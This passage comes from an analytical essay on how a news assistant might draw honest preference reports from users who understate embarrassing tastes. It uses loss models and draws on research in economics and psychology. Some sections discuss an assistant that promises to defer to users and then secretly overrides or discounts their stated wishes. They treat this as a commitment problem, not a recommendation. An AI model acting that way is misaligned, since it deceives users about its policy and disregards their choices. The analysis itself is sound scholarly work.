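So a user loses least by denying a preference when the assistant serves it anyway. Saying 0 instead of 6 always spares this user 12 in embarrassment. It makes the digest worse by 36 under deference, but by only 3 under half-weight discounting, by 1 with the fixed range, and not at all under overriding. A complete denial therefore leaves the user worse off overall only under deference.

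The floor also attracts users who want much more than it provides. Someone who wants 9 items could ask for 8 and have a total loss of 17, including 16 from embarrassment. If they say 0, they get 5 items and a loss of 16. With k = 2, everyone who wants up to about 9.2 items does best to say 0, so the assistant learns almost nothing from their reports. A lower floor attracts fewer users. If it were 2 instead of 5, the user who wants 6 would go back to saying 5, because getting only 2 items would mean a loss of 16.

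An upper limit has this effect on a taste people are proud of, but not on one they are ashamed of. Suppose a user wants 4 foreign-news items and gains 2 in self-respect for each one they claim to want. The user would ask a deferring assistant for 5 and get 5. If the assistant never sends more than 5, the user can ask for 10 and still get 5.

Hiding the policy helps only until the user works it out. A user who doesn't suspect discounting says 5 and gets 6.5, which is closer to 6 than they would get under deference. Once they work out the rule, they say 0 and get 4. Judged by the digest alone, secret discounting beats deference only if it stays secret more than 80% of the time. A hidden floor has the same weakness, because a user can discover it by saying 0 once and receiving 5 items.

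Image and outcome motives can also cancel each other out. Suppose the user knows that the assistant averages its inference with their report, but the assistant has now inferred 4 instead of 8. A user who wants 6 would report 8 if they felt no embarrassment. With k = 2, their best report is 4, which matches the assistant's inference. The assistant would take this as confirmation, although its estimate is too low by 2.

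These numbers are based on the assumption that every item is equally embarrassing and that the audience takes the user at their word. If the audience knew that people understate their requests by one item, it would take a request for 5 to mean 6. But the user would still have to understate, because if they asked for 6, the audience would think they wanted 7.

### Getting something without asking for it

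The table implies that an embarrassed user would prefer an assistant that ignores their denials to one that obeys them, since their total loss is 4 under overriding and 11 under deference. The appeal is that they don't have to ask for what they want, and an experiment on cheating suggests that this can matter a great deal. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people in the United States reported ten die rolls, earning one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents.

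Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program. One group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", and about 75% told the program to be honest. Another group chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who delegated were very similar.

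Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's moral reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. People who write a rule have to spell out the lie, while people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. A user whose assistant overrides their denials can protect their image even more easily, because they can get the gossip while insisting they never wanted it.

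The experiment doesn't isolate this motive, though. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which makes 15% look worse than it might otherwise, although the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. Explicit rules also reduced honesty, from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected and vagueness can't explain. Participants' answers about feelings such as guilt showed no clear pattern. The participants also wanted money they weren't entitled to, which is more serious to admit than a liking for gossip.

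Another experiment bears on whether people treat the assistant itself as an audience. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between human and AI agents. When the task was declaring income for tax, people told AI agents to declare 82.9% of it on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Putting the request into words seems to have mattered more than who received it. But the participants knew that researchers would collect both sets of instructions, so they always had a human audience.

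People may also choose an agent that will do what they want without being asked. In a supplementary study, participants saw how agents had reported earlier rolls and preferred to pick dishonest ones. By the same reasoning, some users might pick an assistant because it is known for ignoring denials.

### When people think a machine can read them

People should be less inclined to lie to protect their image if lying no longer protects it. Psychologists have tested this since 1971 with the "bogus pipeline", a fake machine that they tell participants is a nearly infallible lie detector. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993) explain in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity* that it might work because admitting to an unpopular attitude looks bad, but being caught denying it looks worse, since the person is then judged for both the attitude and the lie.

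*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) pooled 31 studies and found that people gave less flattering answers when they believed a machine could detect their lies. The average difference was 0.40 standard deviations, according to *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline* (Aguinis and Henle, 2001). If answers follow a normal distribution, an average participant with the machine was more candid than about 66% of those without it. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

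The effect was much smaller for smoking. Aguinis and colleagues combined 30 comparisons and found an average difference of 0.13 in how many people said they smoked regularly. Aguinis and Henle report larger effects when researchers presented the test more credibly.

Simunović and Žeželj (2023), in *Managing Self-Presentation*, tried a version closer to a modern assistant. Students spoke their answers into a microphone, and the researchers told some of them that software would detect lies in their voices. On a 14-point scale of extreme self-flattery, the students who believed this averaged 2.4, compared with 4.5 in a control group. The groups had only 18 and 16 students, respectively, and differences on the other measures were less clear. In a later experiment, the fake software also worked better than rewarding people with points for sincerity.

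There is little recent evidence. Zaal and colleagues found only three bogus pipeline experiments published between 2017 and 2021, of which one clearly worked and two had mixed results. Researchers also usually assume that less flattering answers are truer. That is probably true on average, but some people may confess to more than they feel.

Users would probably be less honest with a news assistant than participants in these studies were with the fake machine. The participants thought the machine couldn't be wrong, but a user who wants 6 and sees an inference of 8 knows that the assistant is wrong. The error lets them truthfully say that 8 is too many and then name any number they like. The fake machine also doesn't remove the embarrassment of admitting to something people would rather hide.

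A gentler approach is to make the admission less embarrassing. For example, an assistant might first say that people vary a lot in how much gossip they enjoy. Zaal and colleagues found that such forgiving wording reduced flattering answers in all 18 experiments that tried it, although these came from only four papers. Suppose it halves k from 2 to 1. The user would then say 5.5 instead of 5 to a deferring assistant, and 2 instead of 0 to one that openly discounts. They would still say 0 to an overriding assistant, or to one with a floor of 5, because even slight embarrassment outweighs what they would gain from honesty.

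### What patients keep from clinicians

People hide information even from someone who needs it to help them. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 4,510 adults in the United States in two online samples. In the first, whose average age was 36, 81% had at some point avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven kinds of relevant fact, such as an unhealthy diet or not taking a prescribed drug as instructed. In the second, where everyone was at least 50, 61% had done so.

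Patients' most common reason for withholding information was that they didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. When the survey offered this reason, the younger sample chose it 82% of the time and the older sample 64%. They chose embarrassment 61% and 50% of the time, respectively. About a third of the time, patients didn't want the information in their medical record, and about 13% of the time they didn't want the clinician to tell their family.

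Image explains only part of this. About a third of the time, patients wanted to avoid a difficult change that the clinician would recommend, which is an outcome motive. Fear of a lecture is partly an outcome motive too, since a patient who doesn't care what the doctor thinks of them may still want to avoid a long talk about saturated fat. An assistant that answered each request for gossip with a remark about better reading habits would give users the same reason to lie.

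Patients most often withheld their disagreement with the clinician's recommendation; 46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older sample had done so. Some users who think an inference is wrong may also say nothing, so an assistant that looks only at denials could miss many of its errors.

The survey is limited as evidence about denials because withholding a fact is easier than stating a false one. The participants may also have reconstructed their reasons afterwards, and neither sample was random. Levy and colleagues expect that any participants who weren't frank in the survey understated how much they hide, which would make the true rates higher.

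According to medical folklore, clinicians should double the amount patients say they drink. Like quiet discounting, this rule leads clinicians to misjudge honest patients, and patients who know the rule can compensate for it.

### Whether users are entitled to an image

One could object that people present themselves selectively all the time, and that an assistant that tries to get past this may be intruding. Psychologists have had a similar argument about the bogus pipeline. According to Aguinis and Henle, critics say the method violates people's dignity, privacy and autonomy by forcing them to disclose personal things. It may also make them face truths that hurt their self-esteem. Defenders reply that few participants have become upset, that participants can withdraw, and that the knowledge gained can outweigh the harm.

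Aguinis and Henle asked 180 potential participants to read about such studies. They generally thought the research was worth doing, but expected that it might cause some unpleasant feelings. However, they were only imagining the experience, and it is easier to approve of an experiment on other people than to have a machine contradict what you say about yourself.

The concern about privacy applies even to an assistant that really has an estimate and is open about it, though the criticism of the fake machine doesn't. A user who wants 6 gossip items but tells a deferring assistant 5 gives up one item to look slightly better, which may be sensible if they care about their image. An assistant that adds the item back because they "really" want 6 assumes that their image doesn't matter to them.

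Respect for a user's image doesn't always favour deference. With a floor of 5, the embarrassed user gets the same 5 items without asking for any, and their total loss falls from 11 to 1. But a user who sincerely wants no gossip also says 0 and gets 5 items, so their loss rises from 0 to 25. With only these two kinds of user, the floor would reduce the average loss only if more than about 71% of them were embarrassed. If the assistant counted only the digest, the floor would have no benefit, because the embarrassed user gets 5 items either way.

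The case for letting people keep up an image is weaker when much depends on the truth. Levy and colleagues give the example of a patient who hides a medicine they are taking, so the clinician unknowingly prescribes another that is dangerous to take with it. Understating an interest in celebrities carries no comparable risk.

A denial that seems to protect the user's image may also be a decision. *Recommended Selves* discusses an argument by the philosopher Casey Doyle that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. On this view, a user who reads 6 gossip items a day and says they want 4 may be deciding how much gossip to care about from now on. If the assistant attributes their answer to embarrassment and sends 6, it makes that decision harder to keep.

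## Using the inference to check the report

An assistant can also keep its inference out of the digest and use it only to check what the user says. It does what the user asks, but charges them if their report disagrees with the inference. If the inference is right more often than not, a false report will disagree with it more often than a true one, so a large enough charge makes honesty the better choice for the user even when the inference is fairly unreliable.

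### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an assistant offers only two digests, one with 6 gossip items and one with 8, and a user loses 3 to embarrassment for each item they ask for. A user who wants 8 and says so loses 24, all of it to embarrassment. If they ask for 6, they lose 18 to embarrassment and 4 because the digest is wrong, a total of 22. They lose 2 less by lying, even though the assistant defers.

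Now suppose the assistant asks for the number before showing its estimate, and charges P if the two differ. The estimate is right with probability q. An honest user pays when the estimate is wrong, which costs (1 − q)P on average. A liar pays when it is right, which costs qP. Lying therefore adds

qP − (1 − q)P = (2q − 1)P

to the expected charge, and is unprofitable if the user gains less than this from it. If q is 0.5, the estimate is no better than a coin toss and no penalty works.

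| Accuracy of the estimate (q) | Penalty needed per unit gained by lying | Average charge to an honest user, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.125 |

For the user who gains 2 by asking for 6, the penalty must exceed 10 at 60% accuracy, or 2.5 at 90%.

If the penalty is money, the assistant can refund the average amount honest users lose by paying everyone that amount, whatever they report. With a penalty of 10 and 60% accuracy, the payment would be 4. Honest users would gain 4 six times in ten and lose 6 four times in ten, so they would break even on average. Liars would lose 2 on average, which cancels what they gain by lying.

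The general idea comes from Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). They considered a seller whose bidders value an item similarly, so that each bid is evidence of what the others are likely to be. The seller can make each bidder's payment depend on how well their bid fits the others, so that honest bidders break even on this part of the payment and liars lose. An assistant's inference could replace the other bids as the check on a user's report.

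When users can name any number, the charge can grow with the gap between the user's report, r, and the assistant's estimate, s. Suppose the charge is c(r − s)², and the estimates are right on average for this user, with an average squared error of V. If the user actually wants θ, the expected charge is c(r − θ)² + cV, which is smallest for an honest report. A user who wants 6 items, and whose embarrassment is 2 per item, asks a deferring assistant for 5. With this charge and c = 3, they would ask for 5.75. But if the estimates are usually off by 2, V is 4 and even an honest user faces an average charge of 12.

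The charge can also lead users to lie if the estimates are wrong on average. Suppose the estimates lean towards the typical reader's taste, so that a user who wants 6 can expect an estimate of 5.5. With c = 3, that user would do best to report about 5.6, even if they weren't embarrassed at all.

### An experiment with brain scans

Krajbich et al. (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, tried this kind of check on the free-rider problem, which arises when a group decides whether to buy something that all its members will enjoy, such as a security guard for their building. If members who say they value the guard more have to pay more, they have a reason to understate how much they value the guard, and the group may not hire one who would have been worth the money.

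Under an ideal rule, the members would pay for the guard whenever its total benefit exceeded its cost, their payments would add up to exactly that cost, honesty would be a dominant strategy, and no member would expect to lose by taking part. Economists had proved that no rule can meet all four conditions using only what members report.

Ten subjects each completed 50 rounds of the experiment. In every round, the experimenters assigned the subject either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high value ($8 to $10) for an imaginary good. The good cost $5 per group member, and groups had 5 to 25 members. Subjects saw their value on a screen while lying in a brain scanner, then reported it as low or high. Software trained on the subject's brain activity in the other 49 rounds guessed whether the value was low or high. If the reported values added up to more than the cost, the group got the good. Each member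 then earned their assigned value and paid a tax, which was higher if their report and the software's guess disagreed.

Krajbich et al. told subjects that the software had guessed correctly 60% of the time in an earlier experiment. In this one it was correct 56% of the time, although the subjects expected 64%. They were honest almost every time, misreporting about 3.5% of low values and 0.5% of high ones. The groups got 93% of the surplus (benefits minus costs) possible if everyone's value had been known. Krajbich et al. calculated that the best rule without scans would have achieved 23%. No subjects played under that rule, so the experiment doesn't show how honest people would have been without the scanner.

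The software's 56% accuracy is only one and a half standard errors above guessing. Subjects' honesty must have depended on what they believed about the software, as it does in bogus pipeline studies, which use fake lie detectors. But the belief was reasonable here, since the software had done better in the earlier experiment.

The experimenters also took care to make the incentives clear. Subjects attended a separate session a day or two beforehand, where they saw calculations of what they would earn by lying and by telling the truth, and took a quiz (Krajbich 2011, a doctoral thesis that gives the full methods). They were free to misreport and even to try to control their brain activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people tell the truth when they know it pays, but not that they would work this out from using a product.

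The thesis also proves that any informative signal of what people value can replace the brain scan. Krajbich et al. suggest pupil dilation, for example, and a reading history might also work. The proof covers cases where people can pay each other and a dollar is worth the same to everyone whatever else happens.

A more serious difference from the digest is that the experimenters assigned the values, so they knew who was lying and how often the software was right. The software also had an easier job, because it only had to detect a reaction to a number the subject had just read. Nobody assigns a user's taste for gossip, so an assistant can measure how well it predicts what the user reads, but not how often it is right about what would suit them. If it estimates that it is right 90% of the time and sets a penalty of 2.5, but is really right 60% of the time, lying adds only 0.5 to the expected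 penalty, so the user who gains 2 by lying will still lie.

### Applying the check to an assistant

A user who denies an inference has already seen it, so it no longer works as a check on their report. Once a user knows that the estimate is 8, they avoid the penalty by saying 8 and incur it in full by saying 6, whether or not 6 is true. With a penalty of more than 10, a user who wants 6 does better to say 8 and accept two unwanted items, so the penalty produces agreement rather than honesty. The assistant has to ask before revealing its estimate, and even then users may learn to guess the next estimate from the last one. Krajbich et al. avoided this by giving subjects no feedback until the experiment was over.

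Most assistants also can't charge or refund money. They could punish a mismatch with a worse digest, but a penalty of 10 would require missing the user's favourite number by more than three items. At 60% accuracy, honest users would get such a digest four days in ten, for an average loss of 4, the same as if the assistant had overridden a wish for 6 and sent 8. Unlike a fine, a bad digest benefits nobody, so the assistant would have nothing to give back. At 90% accuracy the average loss would be only 0.25, which users might accept.

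An assistant that charges for a subscription could offer a rebate when the two numbers agree. Some users would still dislike the gamble. Krajbich et al. note that it is harder to make participation worthwhile for people averse to risk or losses, though a more accurate signal reduces the problem.

If the check deters all lying, every user it penalizes is honest. An assistant that took this into account would treat each mismatch as its own mistake, and its only reason to impose the penalty would be that users must expect it to keep reporting honestly.

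Average accuracy also hides the users whom the assistant consistently misreads. Suppose it infers users' tastes correctly 60% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time for people who tap on gossip out of boredom. With a penalty of 10, these users would face an average penalty of 6 for being honest and 4 for lying. Real models may misread some groups of users in this way, as Gemma seemed to in Neplenbroek and colleagues' simulations. These users have the most reason to deny an inference, and the penalty would affect them most.

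Finally, the estimate must be hard for users to manipulate. Krajbich et al. acknowledge that their method might fail if subjects could interfere with the scanner, and a reading history is much easier to interfere with than a brain scan. If a user who wants 8 can lower the chance of a mismatch by 20 percentage points by skipping some gossip for a few days, a penalty of 10 makes skipping it worth up to 2 to them. A larger penalty therefore gives a liar more reason to distort their behavior as well as their report.

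Honest users have the opposite incentive, because they pay less when the estimate is accurate. They might avoid tapping on things they don't care about, or tell the assistant when someone else has used their phone. This would improve the estimate, but it would also make users a little self-conscious about what they read.

### Checking people against each other

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't need any estimate of an individual's taste. It asks people a question and also asks them to predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

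ln(x/y)

where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. Answers that are more common than people expected score well. People also earn points for accurate predictions, and those with the highest totals receive a bonus.

The method relies on people treating their own tastes as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose gossip fans think that 40% of readers are fans, and other readers think that only 20% are. A fan who knows this expects the average prediction to be about 26%, because it includes the other readers' lower guesses. The fan therefore expects to score about 0.42 points for admitting they like gossip and −0.17 for denying it. By the same reasoning, someone who isn't a fan expects 0.06 for saying so and −0.14 for pretending to be one.

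These calculations assume that other people are honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, point out that Prelec's proof also requires infinitely many respondents, although later methods need far fewer. They prove that if the designer doesn't know beforehand how answers are distributed, no such method can always pay honest people more than people who consistently swap the labels. If every fan denied liking gossip and everyone else claimed to like it, they would all earn as much as if they had told the truth.

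Kong and Schoenebeck's own method asks each person many similar questions and pays them according to how much their answers reveal about another person's. Garbling answers can only make them less revealing, so with enough questions honesty is a dominant strategy. This suits tasks such as grading, where two people judge the same essay. It would give users less reason to be honest about whether they like gossip, because one reader's taste reveals little about another's.

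The truth serum has had mixed results in experiments. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, cite successful tests with coin flips and dice rolls, and promising ones on sensitive topics. Their own study was a registered report, so the journal approved the design before they collected data. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that most people would hesitate to endorse, such as that some groups are inferior to others. About two-thirds read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top half would earn a bonus. The rest received only the ordinary payment.

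Neville and Williams had predicted that the truth serum would lead people to admit to more disreputable opinions, but people admitted to fewer. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged about 23 with the truth serum and 25 without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Some participants in the truth serum group received part of their bonus halfway through to convince them that the scheme was real, but this made no difference.

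Participants who expected someone to examine their answers may have tried harder to look good. The bonus, only £1 in total, may also have been too small to make up for the discomfort. But Neville and Williams didn't know what anyone really thought, so they can't rule out that the lower scores were more honest. For instance, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may have been the respectable answer among participants who were mostly young. Still, an earlier registered report by Schoenegger and Verheyen also found no benefit. A developer would have little reason to expect the method to work on embarrassed users of a news assistant.

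### Audits

An organisation that can check the truth in some cases doesn't have to punish honest people by mistake. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) analyses an agency that gives something everyone wants, such as housing, to people who score above a threshold. The score depends on both official records and what applicants say about themselves. The agency can investigate a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying gets nothing and pays a fine.

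Suppose the housing is worth 1 to an applicant who doesn't qualify, the fine is c, and the agency investigates with probability p. An applicant who lies gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses c with probability p, so lying has no expected gain if p is at least 1/(1 + c). With a fine of 4, investigating one applicant in five is enough.

Estornell and colleagues prove that an agency without audits can be sure of honest answers only if it ignores them when deciding, which amounts to overriding. With audits, its best policy is to give everyone who might have qualified by lying the same chance of being investigated. Every lie that qualifies someone is worth the same, so if the agency investigated some reports less often, liars would submit those. It can skip applicants who had nothing to gain from lying, and should always investigate a report that can't be true.

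An assistant can't audit a taste in this way, because there is no record to look up. It could ask the user's friends or look at more of what the user has read, but that would only give it another estimate, which might also be wrong.

### Age checks in ChatGPT

A user's age is easier to prove than a preference, and ChatGPT already combines what users say about their age with what it infers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026 the system estimates whether each user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and the age of their account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age, so the statement counts as one piece of evidence among several.

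If the system concludes that a user may be under 18, it can move them to a restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. A user moved from the adult version can return by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, an official identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Entering a different date of birth isn't enough to change the result.

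These rules limit what a minor can gain by lying, but they don't create an incentive to tell the truth. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 risks nothing, because if the system catches them, they get the same teen version they would have gotten by being honest. With no fine, the audit formula requires checking everyone who claims to be an adult. OpenAI comes close to this in Italy. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, it can deactivate the accounts of users there who miss a deadline for proving their age.

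Elsewhere, lying seems to work quite often. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests in which testers registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. The system never moved these accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that testers sent about 1,000 messages over a week, mentioning things such as puberty and middle-school homework. The system considers how people use their accounts over time, so it may need more than a week of evidence, but a child can benefit from the lie within that week.

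Eventually the testers wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the testers kept their adult accounts. By Estornell and colleagues' reasoning, this kind of statement least needs checking. Few adults would gain anything by pretending to be 13 and losing features, although some might say it in a story or a joke.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also labelled some adults as teenagers, and that they worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. An honest adult in this position has to choose between submitting a selfie and using a restricted chatbot.

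A news assistant could offer a similar appeal that requires effort instead of proof. Suppose it keeps sending 8 gossip items unless the user changes a setting, and the effort of changing it counts as a loss of 1. A user who wants 6 would gain 4 from the change, so they would make it. A user who wants 8, and said 6 only to look good, would make their own digest worse by changing it. What users say would still be unreliable, but the assistant could tell from the setting who meant it. This is nearly the same as deference, except that honest users have to make a small effort. Someone who wants 7 would gain only 1, so they might not bother.

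### Quotas

If an assistant makes the same kind of decision many times, it can limit how often a user gives each answer. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) developed this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. The method requires no payments and no estimate of what the user wants on a particular day.

Suppose a user wants 9 gossip items on slow days and 5 on busy days. Each kind of day is equally likely, and only the user knows which it is. The assistant thinks 3 fewer would be better for them, so it would like to send 6 on slow days and 2 on busy ones. If it did this, the user would claim every day was slow, because on a busy day 6 items is closer to 5 than 2 is. The assistant would learn nothing from these claims and would do best to send 4 items every day. The user's average loss would be 13 and the assistant's would be 4.

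Now suppose the assistant requires the user to call exactly five days in every ten slow. Calling a busy day slow reduces the user's loss that day from 9 to 1, but they must then call a slow day busy, which raises their loss on that day from 9 to 49, so they do best to be honest whenever the quota allows it. If five of the ten days are slow, the user's average loss falls to 9 and the assistant's to 0.

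There won't always be exactly five slow days. If there are six, the user has to call one of them busy. With a ten-day quota, forced misreports affect about 12% of days, and the average losses are about 11 for the user and 2 for the assistant. With a 100-day quota, they affect only 4% of days, and the losses fall to 9.6 and 0.6. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that such losses become negligible as the number of decisions grows, provided the decisions are independent.

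A quota may also help embarrassed users. Everyone with the same quota asks for the larger digest equally often, so no one can tell from the total number of requests how much any of them likes gossip.

But to set the quota, the assistant must know how often the user has slow days. A user who says "6, not 8" about the digest in general is disputing this sort of knowledge. If eight in ten of their days are slow and the quota is five, they have to call three slow days busy, losing an extra 40 each time. The assistant could raise the quota for users who kept using it up, but then every user would have a reason to use it up.

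## Whether an assistant can commit to its policy

An assistant that raises a user's quota because they keep using it up is changing its rules in response to what it has learned. An assistant could do this under almost any policy. For example, a user who wants 6 gossip items tells a deferring assistant so because they expect to get 6. But the assistant then knows what they want, and may prefer to send a different number.

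Even an assistant whose only goal is to serve the user can have a reason to break a promise to defer. Averaging a user's sincere report with the assistant's own estimate is often slightly more accurate than deferring, so the assistant could serve users better by promising to defer and then secretly averaging. But this works only while users believe the promise, because otherwise they will exaggerate their preferences.

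The assistant lacks commitment, meaning that nothing the user can rely on holds it to its policy when departing from that policy would later look better.

### The ratchet effect

Memory makes the problem worse, because the assistant can keep its word today and still use the user's answer later to override their preference. Suppose an assistant thinks every user would be better off with two fewer gossip items than they want, so it would prefer to send 4 to a user who wants 6. In the first week, it asks for a number and sends exactly that many each day. In the second week, it doesn't ask again, but sends the number it thinks best based on the first week's answer.

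If the user knows that the assistant will subtract 2 in the second week, their best request is 7, which gets them 7 items and then 5. An assistant that understands this will subtract more. In general, if it subtracts d, a user who wants θ asks for θ + d/2. The assistant then subtracts d/2 from the request to recover θ, and another 2 to reach its own ideal. So d = d/2 + 2, which gives d = 4, and a user who wants 6 asks for 8.

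| What the assistant does | Report | Week 1 | Week 2 | User's loss | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers in both weeks, as the user expects | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Defers, then subtracts 2 by surprise | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defers, then subtracts 2, as the user expects | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Defers, then also corrects for exaggeration | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Each week adds a loss equal to the squared gap from 6 for the user and from 4 for the assistant. In the last row, the assistant works out the user's taste perfectly, but both do worse than if it had deferred twice. The surprise in the second row lowers the assistant's loss by 4, but only while users don't expect it.

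Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back or mislead because what they reveal today will worsen their terms tomorrow. The longer the assistant relies on its memory, the stronger the effect. If it used the first week's answer for two more weeks instead of one, the user would ask for 10 at the start and then get 4 a week. With three more weeks, they would need to ask for 12, which the scale doesn't allow. Users with different tastes would then start giving the same answer, and the assistant couldn't tell them apart.

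Both losses are much smaller when the assistant and the user disagree less. If the assistant's target were only one item below the user's, the user would say 7 in the last row, and both losses would fall by three-quarters. If their targets were the same, the user would have no reason to exaggerate.

Most research on the ratchet effect concerns buyers and sellers. For example, suppose half of a magazine's readers would pay up to $10 a month and the other half up to $6. The publisher can charge everyone $6 and make $12 per reader over two months. It could also charge $9 in the first month, then $10 to readers who bought and $6 to those who didn't. If readers were shortsighted, this would make $12.50 per reader. But if they think ahead, the readers who would pay $10 will wait, because buying at $9 saves them $1 now and nothing later, while waiting saves them $4 next month. Nobody buys in the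 first month, and the publisher makes only $6 per reader.

In this example each reader's taste stays the same. Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, let the buyer's taste change between two periods, so a purchase in the first period reveals less about the buyer's taste in the second. This weakens the ratchet effect, and earlier work had found that sellers can then learn something from purchases. But Banchio and Yang prove that a seller who can't commit to future prices never earns more by adjusting them to what it learns than by posting all prices in advance, as long as buyers who value the first item more also tend to value the second more. The proof relies on some technical conditions, including one on what the seller concludes from unexpected behavior.

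A seller who could commit would offer a lower second price to people who had bought the first item, the reverse of what the publisher tried. Loyalty schemes work like this. But a customer's first purchase shows that they would probably pay more, so the seller is tempted to withdraw the discount. Banchio and Yang note that companies change or cancel such schemes, and that customers have brought class actions over them against AutoZone, Staples and AT&T.

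An assistant's equivalent of posting prices in advance is a policy that stays the same whatever the user reveals. This also takes some commitment, but users can check a constant policy more easily than one that depends on their history. The ratchet effect may also disappear when tastes reverse. A user who has had enough gossip after asking for a lot of it all week has less to fear from an assistant that remembers those requests.

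### Choosing what to learn

The assistant in the two-week example could solve its problem by forgetting. Suppose it deletes each request at the end of the week and asks again, and that it can at least keep its word for one week at a time. In the second week it knows nothing about the user. If tastes are spread evenly over the scale, choosing a number on its own would have an expected loss of about 8.3 by its own standards, while deferring again has a loss of 4. The assistant therefore does better by deferring, and the user has no reason to exaggerate. The assistant's total loss over the two weeks is 8, half its loss with a memory.

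*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) gives a general model of a designer who deals with a person over several periods and can commit to the rules for the current period but not for later ones. If the designer could commit to the rules for every period, the revelation principle would allow them to simply ask for the truth. With limited commitment, that no longer works, because the designer learns everything from a truthful answer, and the person may prefer to lie if the designer can't promise not to react to it.

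Doval and Skreta separate what the person reports from what the designer finds out. For example, a user might type 6 into a sealed device, which chooses today's digest and passes on only a belief about the user, such as a 70% chance that they want more than 5 items. They prove that whatever a designer could achieve in equilibrium with a more complicated scheme, it could also achieve with a device like this, to which people always report truthfully. The belief must match what a rational observer would conclude from knowing how the device works.

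Besides making honesty and participation worthwhile, the designer must then also expect its future self to do whatever seems best given the belief the device passes on. The designer chooses how much to learn along with today's outcome, and it may choose to learn less than it could.

This can mean accepting a worse outcome today. In one example, a seller has a single durable item and two periods in which to sell it. Rationing the item in the first period, so that even a willing buyer may not get it, sometimes earns the seller more than posting a price. If the item remains unsold, the buyer may still be keen, so the seller has less reason to cut the price in the second period. In another example, a buyer's first purchase is evidence of what they will want next, and the seller may distort that purchase in either direction to control what it reveals.

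The designer in this model also sees today's outcome, so an assistant that sends exactly 6 items learns that the user asked for 6, even if a sealed device handled the request. To learn less, the assistant could offer only a light digest and a heavy one, but these would suit most users less well. It could avoid that drawback by deleting its record of what it sent. The model doesn't include deletion, though, and users would have to believe that the assistant had deleted the record. Still, an outside auditor can probably check whether a company keeps a record more easily than how an assistant uses one.

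### Putting less weight on conduct

An assistant that keeps records can limit the damage by relying on them less. Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker who can commit should put less weight on conduct than the data seem to justify.

In the lending example described earlier, β is the weight on conduct and the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. If people are responding to a weight of β, the conduct they produce justifies a weight of

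1/(1 + β²)

A naive decision-maker starts by giving conduct a weight of β = 1, because conduct was a perfect guide before anyone had a reason to distort it. People then distort their conduct, and the new data justify a weight of only 0.5. At that weight people distort less, so the next data justify 0.8. Later revisions go to 0.61, then 0.73, and settle at about 0.68, where the data justify the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point.

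Lowering the weight from its fixed-point value to 0.59 reduces the loss from 0.318 to 0.289, even though no statistician could improve on the fixed point with the data at hand. In their introduction, Frankel and Kartik illustrate the result with a move from 0.7 to 0.6.

Reducing the weight helps because people then distort their conduct less. At the fixed point, the distortion in the data would cause a loss of 0.318 even if the decision-maker made the best use of them. At a weight of 0.59, that loss falls to 0.258. Giving the better data too little weight adds 0.031, about half of the 0.060 gained. For a very small reduction, the added loss is a smaller share of the gain, because a slightly wrong weight does almost no harm.

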